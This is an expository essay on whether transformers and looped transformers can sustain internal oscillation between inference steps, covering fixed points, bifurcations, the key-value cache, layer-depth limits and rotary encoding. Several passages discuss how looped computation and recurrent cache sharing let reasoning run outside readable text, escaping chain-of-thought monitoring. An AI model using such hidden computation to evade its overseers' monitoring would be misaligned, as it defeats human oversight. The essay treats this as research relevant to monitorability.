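# Whether neural networks can sustain internal oscillation from one inference step to the next

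## What would count as sustained internal oscillation

A neural network computes activations, which are lists of numbers that change with every input, using weights that stay fixed after training. Sustained internal oscillation would mean that something in those activations keeps oscillating from one step of inference (the running of a trained network) to the next, as a clock's pendulum keeps swinging. An ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has no internal loop in which this could happen. It comes closest when it repeats text it has generated. Networks that feed an internal state back into themselves can oscillate for as long as they run. Some trained ones do, but in many others the oscillation dies away.

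The question comes partly from neuroscience, where rhythm and feedback tend to go together. *Comparison of three gamma oscillations in the mouse entorhinal–hippocampal system* reports that blocking either the excitatory or the inhibitory receptors severely weakened gamma rhythms (fast oscillations, at around 40 cycles per second) in all three regions studied, which suggests a fast loop between excitatory and inhibitory cells. But a rhythm in a recording does not prove that a loop produced it. In *Brain rhythms from delayed interaction of fluctuations*, Payeur, Maler and Longtin (2014) simulated a one-way circuit with no recurrent connections, and a rhythm appeared once all its neurons shared the same noisy input.

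A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it emits a token (a word or a piece of one), and every repetition takes computing time. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, argues that the way the internal state settles determines how much computing time the model needs. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, show that slowly fading oscillations can delay the settling. The repetitions also do part of the model's reasoning in numbers that never appear as text, so anyone who follows the reasoning by reading what the model writes will miss that part.

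### States, update rules and multipliers

A system's state is the list of numbers that one step passes to the next, and its update rule is the function that turns each state into the next one. Kim writes the update rule of a looped transformer as z′ = F(z; h), where z is the state, h is the input and z′ is the next state. Sustained oscillation would count as internal if z kept moving back and forth, or in circles, while F and h stayed the same.

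Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, gives an example in which the state is a single number, updated by the rule h′ = 0.5h + 2. Starting from 0, the rule produces 2, 3, 3.5 and so on towards 4. The value 4 is a fixed point, a state that the update rule maps to itself. If the state is moved from 4 to 4.8, the excess shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2. The factor by which a small disturbance changes at each step, here 0.5, is the multiplier. If the rule is instead h′ = −0.5h + 6, the fixed point is still 4, but the multiplier is −0.5, so a state starting from 0 goes to 6, 3, 4.5 and 3.75, alternating above and below 4. This is about the simplest damped oscillation, meaning one whose amplitude shrinks towards zero under constant input.

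A network's state holds thousands of numbers, so a disturbance can rotate as well as shrink. Very close to a fixed point, the update acts on disturbances almost exactly like multiplication by a matrix, the Jacobian, whose eigenvalues are the multipliers. A real multiplier corresponds to a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips. Complex multipliers come in pairs, r(cos θ ± i sin θ), and each pair corresponds to a plane in which, in suitable coordinates, every step multiplies the disturbance's length by r and rotates it by the angle θ. A full turn therefore takes 360°/θ steps, and r determines whether the rotation grows or fades.

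A fixed point is stable if every multiplier has a size below 1 (Meijer 2019, *Bifurcations of Maps*). The largest of these sizes, the spectral radius, determines the long-run rate of decay. If the slowest-decaying disturbance is multiplied by r at each step, it takes roughly ln(1/δ)/(−ln r) steps to fall to a fraction δ of its initial size. Falling to one per cent takes about 44 steps at r = 0.9 and 458 at r = 0.99. Park and Rusch prove that a slow oscillating component can impose its own rate on the parts of the state to which it couples.

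However, the spectral radius is of little use for predicting the first few steps. Buehlmaier illustrates this with a rule for two numbers, x′ = 0.9x + 5y and y′ = 0.9y. Both multipliers are 0.9, so every disturbance must eventually die out. Yet a disturbance of size 1 in y grows to about 5 after one step and about 19 by the tenth, before decaying to about 0.015 by the hundredth. An observer who stopped at step ten would have reported an instability. The same caution applies to oscillation, because a network's behavior over a dozen steps can be a poor guide to its behavior over a thousand.

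### Three things that "inference step" can mean

In a language model, a step can mean moving up one layer, running a shared block once more, or generating one more token. Whether the network can sustain internal oscillation depends on which kind of step is meant.

A layer step happens within one forward pass, a single run of the input through all the layers that ends in a prediction. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for every token, the residual stream. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes this as x′ = x + f(x), with a different f for each layer. That makes the stack a kind of dynamical system, with depth in place of time. But it stops after between 6 and about 100 steps, so long-run concepts such as attractors have to be replaced with finite-time versions. An oscillation with a period of 12 layers would complete only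 eight full cycles in 100 layers. And because the rule changes at every layer, the oscillation might come from the sequence of weights, much as regular bumps in a road make a car bounce.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) finds that about 98 per cent of the eigenvalues, or multipliers, of the average layer Jacobian come in complex pairs, in every model and layer it examined. This shows that layers rotate activations, but not that activations cycle, which would require the rotations of successive layers to line up. Farid reviewed about 200 papers on language models as dynamical systems and found none that tests for limit cycles over layers.

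Each loop iteration runs a shared block once more. The weights and input stay the same, so the textbook definitions apply here with the least adjustment. Buehlmaier distinguishes three outcomes: the state settles, stays bounded without settling, or grows without limit. Only the second could be sustained oscillation, and the motion may still be irregular.

A token step generates one more token. What passes from one step to the next depends on the architecture. A recurrent network or a state-space model (which carries a fixed-size state from token to token by a linear update) overwrites the same list of numbers at each token, and those numbers can in principle return to earlier values. For an ordinary transformer, Farid takes the state to be the whole context, meaning all the text so far. This state grows with every token, so it never returns to an earlier value. When people say that a transformer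 is in a loop, they are referring only to the most recent tokens.

A model can oscillate at one level and not at another. A looped transformer's hidden state might oscillate for fifty iterations while the model computes one token, with none of that oscillation carrying over to the next token. Training has its own oscillations as the weights change, but these stop when training ends.

### Why dissipation does not rule out oscillation

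The word "dissipative" has two meanings that bear on the common objection that networks are dissipative systems and that such systems run down. In the everyday sense, a chip dissipates energy by turning electric power into heat. In dynamical systems theory, an update rule is dissipative if applying it to every state in a region produces a region of smaller volume.

The two meanings of dissipation coincide for a pendulum. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, shows that friction both drains the pendulum's energy and contracts areas in the plane of angle and speed, at a rate equal to the damping coefficient, while a frictionless pendulum conserves both. In a network the two are separate, so the hardware's energy use doesn't indicate whether activations oscillate. A chip gives off much the same heat whether it multiplies a state by 1.25, which expands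 it, or by 0.9, which shrinks it, and someone who worked through the same update with pencil and paper would find the same fixed points and cycles.

Contraction of volume makes a pendulum with friction and no clockwork spiral into rest, but a region can also shrink onto a closed curve, which, like a point, has no area. Rothman describes a limit cycle as a balance in which the energy supplied equals, on average, the energy dissipated, and states that start inside or outside the cycle both end up on it. This requires both dissipation and something that builds small motions up again. Course notes from MIT explain that in the van der Pol equation, a classic model of current in a vacuum tube, the damping is positive when the swing is large and negative when it is small, so large swings shrink and small ones grow.

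Suppose each step turns a point in the plane by 30 degrees around the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.9. The multipliers (eigenvalues) of this rule are 0.9(cos 30° ± i sin 30°), or about 0.779 ± 0.45i, and a full turn takes 12 steps. A point that starts at distance 1 is at distance 0.28 after one turn and at 0.9²⁰, about 0.12, after 20 steps. Each coordinate, plotted against time, traces a fading wave.

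With a factor of exactly 1 in place of 0.9, the point circles for ever, but this oscillation is fragile. Rothman points out that any multiple of a solution to a linear equation is also a solution, so a linear rule does not fix the amplitude. If a disturbance moves the point from distance 1 to distance 1.1, it stays at 1.1 until the next disturbance moves it again. Rounding errors in a computer are small disturbances of this sort. The factor must also be exactly 1. At 0.99 the amplitude falls to 37 per cent of its starting value in a hundred steps, and at 1.01 it grows 2.7-fold.

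A limit cycle, by contrast, is an isolated closed orbit, meaning that nearby orbits wind towards it or away from it. The tutorial *Quantum synchronization* (2026) notes that linear equations can produce closed orbits but generally not limit cycles, and that a nonlinear oscillator need not have a limit cycle either.

The other rule keeps the 30-degree turn but changes the distance r according to r′ = r(1.25 − r²). The distance stops changing at r = 0.5, where 1.25 − r² equals 1. A point that starts at 0.1 moves out to 0.1 × 1.24 = 0.124, then to 0.153 and 0.188, and after one full turn of 12 steps it has reached 0.491. A point that starts at 0.8 drops to 0.8 × 0.61 = 0.488 in one step and then rises gradually toward 0.5. Near the circle, the radial multiplier is the slope of the rule, 1.25 − 3r², which is 0.5 at r = 0.5, so each step halves any small error in the amplitude. All starting distances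 between 0 and about 1.118 lead to the same circle.

Pumping enlarges areas within about 0.35 of the origin, and contraction shrinks them beyond that distance. Each step multiplies the area of a small patch of states by 1.25², or about 1.56, at the origin and halves it on the circle, where the cycle lies.

The rule does not restore the phase. If a disturbance pushes the point forward along the circle, the point stays ahead of schedule permanently. Similarly, a jolted pendulum clock returns to its normal swing but not to the correct time. An oscillator has therefore recovered when its amplitude has recovered.

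Transformers contain parts that could play both roles. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard spread, and Buehlmaier notes that it gives [1, 2, 3] and [10, 20, 30] practically the same output. It therefore boosts a small state more, relative to its size, than a large one. Buehlmaier also proves that in a looped transformer which retains less than all of its previous state at each iteration, normalisation keeps every trajectory bounded. Whether the trajectory then settles or circles depends on the weights.

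### How a resting state gives way to a cycle

The damped rotation and the limit cycle are closer relatives than they look. Write the point as a complex number z, and both come, at least for small z, from the rule that Meijer gives as the simplest example of its kind:

z′ = e^(iθ) z (1 + α + d|z|²)

The factor e^(iθ) rotates the state, α is an adjustable parameter and d is a constant. With θ = 30°, d = −1 and α = 0.25, the formula becomes the rule with the cycle at radius 0.5. With α = −0.1, small states shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step, as in the damped rotation. At α = 0, the pair of multipliers at the origin crosses the unit circle (the complex numbers of size 1). As α rises above 0, the resting state loses its stability and a closed curve of radius √α grows out of it. This is the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the discrete-time counterpart of the Hopf bifurcation.

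*Detecting Limit Tori in Non-Smooth Systems* (2026) states the theorem with three conditions. The size of the multipliers must pass through 1 at a nonzero rate as the parameter changes. The angle must not bring a state back to its starting direction within four steps, which excludes quarter turns and third turns. The first Lyapunov coefficient, which depends on how the rule bends near the fixed point, must not be zero.

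The sign of that coefficient, which in the example is the sign of d, determines what kind of curve appears. If it is negative, the curve attracts, as above. If it is positive, the curve is unstable and exists only before the crossing, so after the crossing there is no attracting curve near the origin for the state to settle on. For example, with d = +1 and α = 0.25, the distance follows r′ = r(1.25 + r²) and grows without limit. A measured pair of multipliers slightly larger than 1 in magnitude therefore shows that the resting state is unstable, but not whether a cycle has replaced it.

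Sustained and fading oscillations are hard to tell apart close to the crossing. At α = 0.01 there is an attracting cycle, but its radius is only 0.1 and its radial multiplier is 0.98, so a disturbance takes about 34 steps to halve. At α = −0.01 there is no attracting cycle, but the rotation still has about three quarters of its amplitude after 30 steps.

A state on the closed curve need not repeat exactly. If it turns 30 degrees per step, it returns to the same point every 12 steps, but if the turn is an irrational fraction of the full circle, it never visits the same point twice, even though a plot of it looks just as regular. Meijer also describes phase-locking, in which a rotation close to a simple fraction of a turn locks to that fraction, and the curve then carries a stable cycle of finitely many points. For this question, all of these count as limit cycles because the state returns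 to the same closed path after a disturbance, although a search for exact repeats would miss some of them.

Multipliers can also cross the unit circle on the real axis, at +1 or −1. At +1, two fixed points merge and vanish, and the state moves slowly through the region where they were but does not oscillate. At −1, the state begins to alternate between two values, which is the shortest possible sustained oscillation if it is stable.

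A Neimark–Sacker crossing can also occur in a trained neural network. Kim found one in a small looped transformer as the strength of the input evidence increased. The multipliers at the crossing were 0.9886 ± 0.1504i. Their magnitude is 1 to within rounding, and their angle of 0.151 radians corresponds to about 42 iterations per turn. Just past the crossing, the state stayed bounded and kept moving for as long as Kim followed it.

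### Five tests

Physicists settled most of the criteria long before anyone applied them to language models. *A physical approach to dissipation-induced instabilities* (2018) recounts that Andronov and his collaborators defined a self-oscillator as a system that keeps up a periodic motion despite dissipative losses, using a source of energy with no matching period. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Auto-oscillation*, adds two distinguishing features. The amplitude is largely independent of how the motion started, unlike that of a frictionless pendulum, and the period comes from the system itself, unlike that of a forced vibration. Applying these criteria to neural networks, with one addition for models that read their own output, gives five questions.

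1. *Does a step carry a state over to the next?* If the network computes its activations afresh each time and nothing of them enters the next computation, there is nothing to oscillate. Storage alone is not enough either. The update has to act on its own earlier result, as it does when a recurrent network overwrites its state.

2. *Does the motion continue under constant input?* Constant means that the experimenter repeats the same token, or leaves the same input in place through all the loop iterations, and also stops any signal that marks position from varying. Motion that ceases under these conditions was a driven oscillation. It will not do simply to compare periods: the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that a self-oscillating system adopts the frequency of an outside force if that frequency is close enough to its own, so a match between network and input is compatible with either explanation.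 The one-way circuit of Payeur and colleagues would presumably fail here, since its rhythm arises from fluctuations in what it receives.

3. *Does the motion keep its amplitude?* A rotation with a multiplier of size 0.99 takes 69 steps just to halve, so a short run proves little. Where the multipliers are available they settle the matter sooner than watching does, at least near a fixed point. Motion that fades is a damped oscillation, however many turns it completes first.

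4. *Does it recover from a disturbance?* The experiment is to nudge the state inwards and outwards and see whether the old amplitude comes back. A linear rotation with a factor of exactly 1 passes the test of constant amplitude and fails this one. A lasting shift in phase is no failure. Nor is it a failure if a large push sends the network into a different cycle, because a system can have several, each with its own range of starting states.

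5. *Does it continue when the experimenter fixes the output text?* A language model normally reads the tokens it has just produced, and this closes a loop that runs outside the network. Under greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most probable next token, a model that writes the same sentence over and over may do so indefinitely and may return to the sentence after an interruption. To find out where the oscillation resides, one feeds the model a prescribed text whatever it predicts. If the activations then stop cycling, the text was carrying the oscillation. Iterations of a looped transformer between two tokens meet this condition automatically, because the model writes nothing while they run.

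## What a transformer keeps and what it discards between tokens

An ordinary transformer discards most of what it computes for a token before it starts on the next one. It adds the rest to a store whose existing entries it never changes or removes. Following one token through the network shows why such a store cannot oscillate by itself.

### One token's path through the layers

In *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, Pakniyat (2026) writes out the equations for a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models, using OpenAI's GPT-2 small as the example. This model has 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It looks up a vector of 768 numbers, the embedding, for each token and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. The sum is the token's residual stream as it enters the first layer.

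Each layer then adds to the residual stream twice. The first addition comes from attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. The model normalises each token's vector and multiplies it by three learned matrices, which give a query, a key and a value. It does this in 12 separate heads of 64 numbers each. Within a head, the score between the current token's query and another token's key is their inner product divided by √64. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that sum to 1:

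w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

Each attention head outputs a weighted average of the values. A mask excludes later tokens, so position 10 can draw only on positions 1 to 10. The model combines the outputs of the 12 heads and adds the result to the residual stream.

The second addition comes from the feedforward layer, which processes each position separately. It expands the 768 normalised numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each and compresses the result back to 768. After the twelfth layer, the model converts the last token's vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The decoding procedure chooses a token and appends it to the text, and the next forward pass begins.

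By then most of these numbers are no longer needed, and the software frees the memory that held them. It discards the queries, the attention weights, the expanded feedforward vectors, the successive values of the residual stream and the 50,257 probabilities. It keeps the chosen token and the keys and values from every layer. In GPT-2 small, the keys and values come to 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token, half as many as the feedforward layers alone computed and discarded.

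If the software kept only the text between tokens, each forward pass would be a calculation without a loop. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) represents such a calculation as a directed acyclic graph. Its nodes are elementary operations, and arrows lead from each operation to the ones that use its result. Because the graph has no cycles, one can list the operations so that each uses only the input, the weights and the results of earlier operations. If the input stays the same, the first operation gives the same result as before, so the second does too, and so on to the end. Repeated passes over the same text would therefore produce the same activations.

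Each activation has exactly one value for a given text, so no activation can oscillate while the input stays fixed. Random sampling doesn't change this, because the draw happens after the activations are computed and affects only which text the model receives next.

### The key–value cache

In practice, the software keeps more than the text. Computing attention for a new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and the survey *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) describes storing and reusing them as a common way to avoid recomputing them at every step. This store is called the key–value cache. The model fills it with the prompt's keys and values in one parallel pass, then processes one token at a time. At each layer, it appends the new token's key and value to that layer's list and compares the new query with every key in the list.

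*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes this as the update rule of a dynamical system:

(h_t, o_t) = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

where x_t is the incoming token, h_t is the cache and o_t is the token's final residual vector. A recurrent network has a rule of the same form. The difference lies in what f does to h. In an ordinary transformer, it adds entries at the end of each layer's list and leaves all the old ones as they were.

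The old entries need no revision because appending a token leaves every activation at earlier positions unchanged, as Pakniyat proves. The argument goes layer by layer. The embedding of token 5 depends only on token 5 and its position. If the vectors at positions 1 to 5 don't depend on token 6 at one layer, they don't depend on it at the next layer either, because the mask lets position 5 attend only to positions 1 to 5 and the feedforward layer processes each position separately. So the model would compute the same key for token 5 a thousand tokens later as it did when token 5 was the newest.

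One can therefore also delete the cache and rebuild it from the text. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Under greedy decoding, each model generated the same 30 tokens with and without the cache. They also show that a layer's keys and values follow exactly from the residual vectors entering it. The rebuilt entries match the stored ones bit for bit if the software performs the arithmetic in the same order.

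It does not always do so, because software that processes many tokens at once may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then changes the last digits. If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, this can reverse the choice between them, and the two texts then diverge. A test of thirty tokens is short, so it may not show this. But a divergence caused by rounding would not be evidence of a hidden state that the text fails to determine.

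The software does have to replace old entries in one ordinary situation, when the text outgrows the model's limit (1,024 tokens for GPT-2 small). The oldest token then drops out and the others move down one position. Because each embedding includes a position vector, the model has to recompute the keys and values, but it does so from the remaining text, not from their previous values.

The cache is large. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 8 key–value heads of 128 numbers, and typically stores each number in 2 bytes. With one key and one value for every head, the cache takes

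2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token.

A text of 1,000 tokens therefore needs about 131 megabytes. At the model's full context length of 131,072 tokens, the cache reaches 17.2 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's weights occupy at the same precision. Qasim and colleagues calculate a similar cache size per token, 139,264 bytes, for Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has half as many parameters but wider heads.

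The chosen token is one of about 128,000, so it carries at most 17 bits, while its cache entry holds roughly a million. This comparison is a little misleading, because anyone with the weights and the text can recompute the cache entry, which is stored only to avoid repeating the calculation.

### Does the model forget everything at each token?

Two common descriptions of this arrangement seem to contradict each other. In the first, the model starts from nothing at every token and can use only what it has already written. The lecture notes *Transformers with intermediate steps* (2024) take this view when explaining how a transformer could simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and rewrites symbols on a long tape. According to the notes, a transformer has no memory in which to store the tape, only the steps it has already generated. In the second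 description, the cache keeps the earlier state in full. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) take this view in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, where they treat a decoder-only transformer as a recurrent network whose hidden state has no size limit.

If a transformer's feedforward layer computes an intermediate result among its 3,072 numbers and that result is not carried into the 768 that remain, the computation for the next token cannot access it and may have to derive it again. The keys and values of every earlier token, however, stay in the cache, where they remain available at every layer and do not fade with age. A recurrent network, by contrast, may overwrite a fact just before it is needed.

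Being able to reconstruct the cache from the text doesn't show that it plays no part in the dynamics. The hidden state of a recurrent network can also be reconstructed, by feeding in the same inputs from the same starting point, yet nobody concludes that recurrent networks have no state. The same reasoning applies when those who favour the first description reply, as they often do, that the cache is only an optimisation because the text determines it.

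A recurrent network overwrites its state at each step, whereas a transformer adds a new entry and keeps the old ones. The Turing machine construction in the lecture notes uses these entries to work out what is on the tape without storing a current copy of it. At each step, the model generates a token that records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. To find the current contents of a cell, attention looks up the most recent step at which the machine was on that cell. If the simulated machine alternates forever between two internal states, the tokens alternate too, and the generated text carries the alternation from each step to the next.

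A transformer keeps a memory of earlier tokens but has no running total that each step updates, so the claim that it forgets everything is wrong, though it has some basis. The transformer meets only the first half of the condition that a step must carry over a state and act on it.

A cache of limited size complicates this slightly. TOVA (Token Omission Via Attention), a policy developed by Oren and colleagues, uses the attention weights to decide which entries to drop. In some cases it nearly matched the full model with one eighth of the cache. Under such a policy, the set of surviving entries is a recurrent state, because it depends on which entries survived before. But a dropped entry does not come back, so this state can't return to an earlier value either.

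### Why information moves only upwards

A transformer cannot read a cached vector, write a result computed from it back at the same layer, and read that result at the next token. Such a loop could let the vector take part in an oscillation, but the layout of the layers prevents it. Let h(k, i) be the residual vector at position i after layer k. Apart from the weights, h(k+1, j) depends only on h(k, i) for all positions i up to and including j. An activation at layer k can therefore affect later positions only at layers above k.

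Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe two channels between tokens. Attention carries information upwards through the layers to later positions. Information returns to the bottom of the network only through the generated token, which is the output of one step and the input to the next. A path that avoids the generated text therefore passes through at most as many blocks as the model has layers, which is 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, regardless of the text's length.

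A transformer's depth limits any oscillation that the cache alone might carry. Suppose a 32-layer model has to flip the sign of a number at every token, following the rule s′ = −s, and holds the first value at layer 1. Each new value depends on the previous one, so it can appear one layer higher at the earliest. The alternation therefore reaches the top layer by the thirty-second token and cannot continue. If each update takes two layers, it ends after 16 tokens. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe this as a state that moves deeper into the stack with each input until it runs out of layers.

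The model can still compute the thousandth value of the sequence if it has the position, because the sign depends only on whether the position is odd or even. Mozer and colleagues note that many chains of updates similarly reduce to a single function of the inputs. For example, a thousand turns of 30 degrees amount to one turn of 30,000 degrees. The outputs then look exactly like those of an oscillator, but the model calculates each one afresh. If an experimenter reverses the sign at token 500, the sign at the same layer at token 501 is unaffected, whereas a real oscillator would continue from the reversed value.

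Tirosh and colleagues tested a chain that does not collapse in this way. The model receives a starting arrangement of five objects and a list of reshufflings, and has to name the final arrangement. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length. A two-layer transformer with eight times the usual training solved lists of up to 6 reshufflings, but did no better than chance from 12 onwards. They then gave a model of the same depth an extra connection, which feeds its output distribution back into the input at the next token. When trained one step after another, this model solved every length up to 16, the longest in its training. The connection adds only 7 per cent more parameters, so the lack of a route from output back to input seems to explain the first model's failure better than its size does.

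The same limit makes larger models inconsistent. Mozer and colleagues discuss a conversation in which a man takes the day off, gets out his fishing rod and drives to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice about footwear for a river bank, then rated it highly likely that the bank had a cash machine. Mozer and colleagues connect this with measurements by Lepori and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, in which the word was ambiguous in the shallow layers and took on the river meaning only in deeper layers. The cache keeps the resolved meaning, and the layers above can read it at any later token, but the shallow layers have to start again from the ambiguous word. Newer models rarely make this particular mistake.

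Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that in a network built from recurrent layers, a computational path can go up through the layers and also sideways along the tokens. With 32 layers and 100,000 tokens, such a path can take about 100,000 steps without passing through the generated text, whereas in a transformer it ends after 32.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, make the same comparison without relying on what counts as a layer. They count the elementary operations, each combining two 32-bit numbers, along the longest path that avoids readable text. For a standard transformer they give the approximation

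L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream, S is the length of the text in tokens and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096, so the formula gives 32 × (48 + 0 + 17) = 2,080 operations for a single token and 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624 at full context. Making the text 131,072 times longer lengthens the path by about a quarter. Even that increase comes only from attention having more terms to add up, which takes a few extra rounds of pairwise addition.

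The argument assumes that each layer reads only the keys and values that the same layer wrote. Some looped transformers break this assumption to save memory. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) gives the example of a model with 10 iterations and only 5 cache slots. Iteration 6 overwrites the slot that iteration 1 used, so iteration 1 at the next token reads what iteration 6 wrote. Information can therefore pass from a later iteration to an earlier one at every token without going through the text. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (Fu, 2026) trains models to work with such a connection from the last iteration to the first. The training also makes successive iterations converge on a common limit, which would tend to damp an oscillation within a token, but the connection still provides a route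 for oscillation from one token to the next.

It is not publicly known whether the most capable models still obey the limit. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covered reports that OpenAI had adopted a looped design. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would leave room for a few repetitions of a block. MBaert objects that the statement does not specify whether this is the depth for one token or for a whole text, and a shared cache would change how the two relate. In MBaert's tests of long calculations without written steps, Astra managed chains roughly three times as long as OpenAI's other models did. That is surprising if its depth has barely grown, though a model can also get further by finding shortcuts.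 Among open models, Sheffield and colleagues find that depth closely follows the number of layers, with a few exceptions such as Kimi-K3, some of whose layers carry a recurrent state.

### Rotary position encoding as a clock

There is one respect in which an ordinary transformer can look like an oscillator even when it receives the same token over and over. Most current models encode position by rotation. The method, rotary position encoding, divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. Before computing the scores, the model rotates the points by an angle proportional to the token's position. Qasim and colleagues give the formula. If one numbers the pairs m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, a vector at position p has its pair m turned by the angle pω_m, with

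ω_m = b^(−2m/d)

where d is now the number of numbers per head and b is a constant, typically 10,000.

Take one pair from a query at position t and the matching pair from a key at position s. Before the rotation they have lengths |q| and |k| and point in the directions α and β. Afterwards the directions are α + tω and β + sω. The inner product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the pair contributes |q||k| cos(ω(t − s) + α − β). Adding up all the pairs gives the score:

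score(t, s) = (1/√d) Σ_m A_m cos(ω_m(t − s) + φ_m)

Here A_m is the product of the two lengths and φ_m is the original angle between the pairs. The expression depends on the positions only through the distance t − s.

Suppose a text starts with the marker that models commonly place at position 0, followed by endless copies of one token. At the first layer, every copy has the same query before rotation, so A_m and φ_m in its score with the marker are also the same, and only t changes from token to token. The score is a sum of cosines, 64 of them if the head has 128 numbers. The fastest completes a turn in about 6.3 tokens and the slowest, with b = 10,000, in about 54,000. Since 2π is irrational, even the fastest never returns to exactly the same angle after a whole number of tokens. The attention weights, and therefore the activations, can vary quasi-periodically, without ever exactly repeating,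 even though the incoming token is always the same.

The marker turns out to be essential. The head's output is a weighted average of values, and all copies of the word have the same value v at the first layer. If the marker has the value u and receives the weight w, the output is

v + w(u − v)

so everything that varies does so through w. Without the marker, the output is v at every position, however the scores swing, because the weights sum to 1 and an average of identical vectors is the same vector. The copies then enter the second layer identical, and the same reasoning applies there and at every layer above. In a model whose only position signal is rotary encoding, a text made of nothing but one repeated token produces exactly the same activations at every position.

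Even with the marker, this is a driven oscillation. The software numbers the tokens, and the angle is computed from that number, not from the previous angle. If an experimenter assigned the same position number to every new copy, the score with the marker would stop changing at once. A limit cycle pushed ahead of schedule stays ahead, but disturbing the first layer's activations at token 500 does not shift that layer's rhythm at token 501. The position vectors of GPT-2 small can also make activations vary under a constant token, but they come from a count that the network does not keep.

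The rhythm also weakens as the copies accumulate, because they draw attention weight away from the marker. Suppose the marker's score swings between −2 and 2 while every copy scores 0. With n copies, the marker's weight swings between e^(−2)/(e^(−2) + n) and e²/(e² + n). That range is 1.3 to 42 per cent with 10 copies, 0.14 to 6.9 per cent with 100, and 0.014 to 0.73 per cent with 1,000.

In a real head, the scores of the copies also vary, but only within limits. Pakniyat shows that layer normalisation places every vector on a sphere of fixed radius before the model applies its learned weights, and fixed weights can stretch a vector by only a limited amount. So each copy's share of the attention has a lower bound relative to the marker's, and the marker's weight must eventually fall at least as fast as 1/n. At the second layer the copies are no longer identical, because the first layer has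 passed on some of its oscillation. But late copies differ from each other less and less, and the share of attention that any fixed group of early copies receives shrinks towards zero. The same holds at every layer above, and the activations approach a constant.

How long the fading takes depends on the attention head. Trained models often give much of their attention to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. If the marker's score exceeds the others by 10, its weight falls to one half only after about e¹⁰, or 22,000, copies, and the rhythm may then last for most of a long text. In layers with sliding-window attention, which covers only a fixed number of recent tokens, the fading ends abruptly. If the first layer is of this type, its output is constant once the marker has left the window. Gemma 3 4B has such windows in 29 of its 34 layers, according to Qasim and colleagues.

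In a short recording, an amplitude that declines in proportion to 1/n can look like an oscillation that is close to sustaining itself. The multiplier fitted from one token to the next would be about 0.99 at token 100, 0.999 at token 1,000 and 0.9999 at token 10,000. A damped oscillation near a fixed point keeps the same multiplier throughout, so a fitted value that approaches 1 as the text gets longer suggests dilution instead.

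## Rotation from layer to layer in ordinary transformers

If nothing in an ordinary transformer can circulate between tokens without passing through the text, the only other place to look for an oscillation is across the layers, with depth taking the place of time. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so its Jacobian, the matrix that acts on small disturbances, has the form J = I + R. The identity matrix I passes a disturbance on unchanged, and R describes how the attention and feedforward parts respond to it.

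Suppose that in some plane R has the rows (−0.1, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.1). The multipliers of J are then 0.9 ± 0.2i, so the layer shrinks a disturbance in that plane to 92 per cent of its length and turns it by about 12.5 degrees. If 29 consecutive layers all did this in the same plane, they would rotate the disturbance through a full circle. The measurements below cover how much single layers turn a disturbance and whether the turns add up across layers.

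### The path of the activations

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 text samples. They took one snapshot before attention and one before the feedforward part of each of the 32 layers, which gives 64 snapshots per sample, each with 4,096 numbers.

A number that oscillated around zero would change sign repeatedly through the layers. Averaged over the samples, most of the 4,096 numbers kept their sign and grew, changing fastest in the last third of the network. Neighbouring snapshots were strongly correlated, at more than 0.8 even in the early layers. These results don't rule out every kind of rotation, because averaging hides oscillations whose phase differs from text to text, and a steady rotation of 30 degrees per snapshot would still produce correlations of about 0.87. But when projected onto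 its main directions, the path curved from one region to another.

The two researchers also moved the state to other points in this projection and followed it through the next 12 snapshots. After a displacement at the first layer or at layer 7, it drifted back towards where it had been. After displacements at later layers, it moved systematically, but not back. The early layers therefore correct some errors, which is one property of an attracting cycle, but they return the state towards a path that it follows only once.

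### Complex pairs and chance

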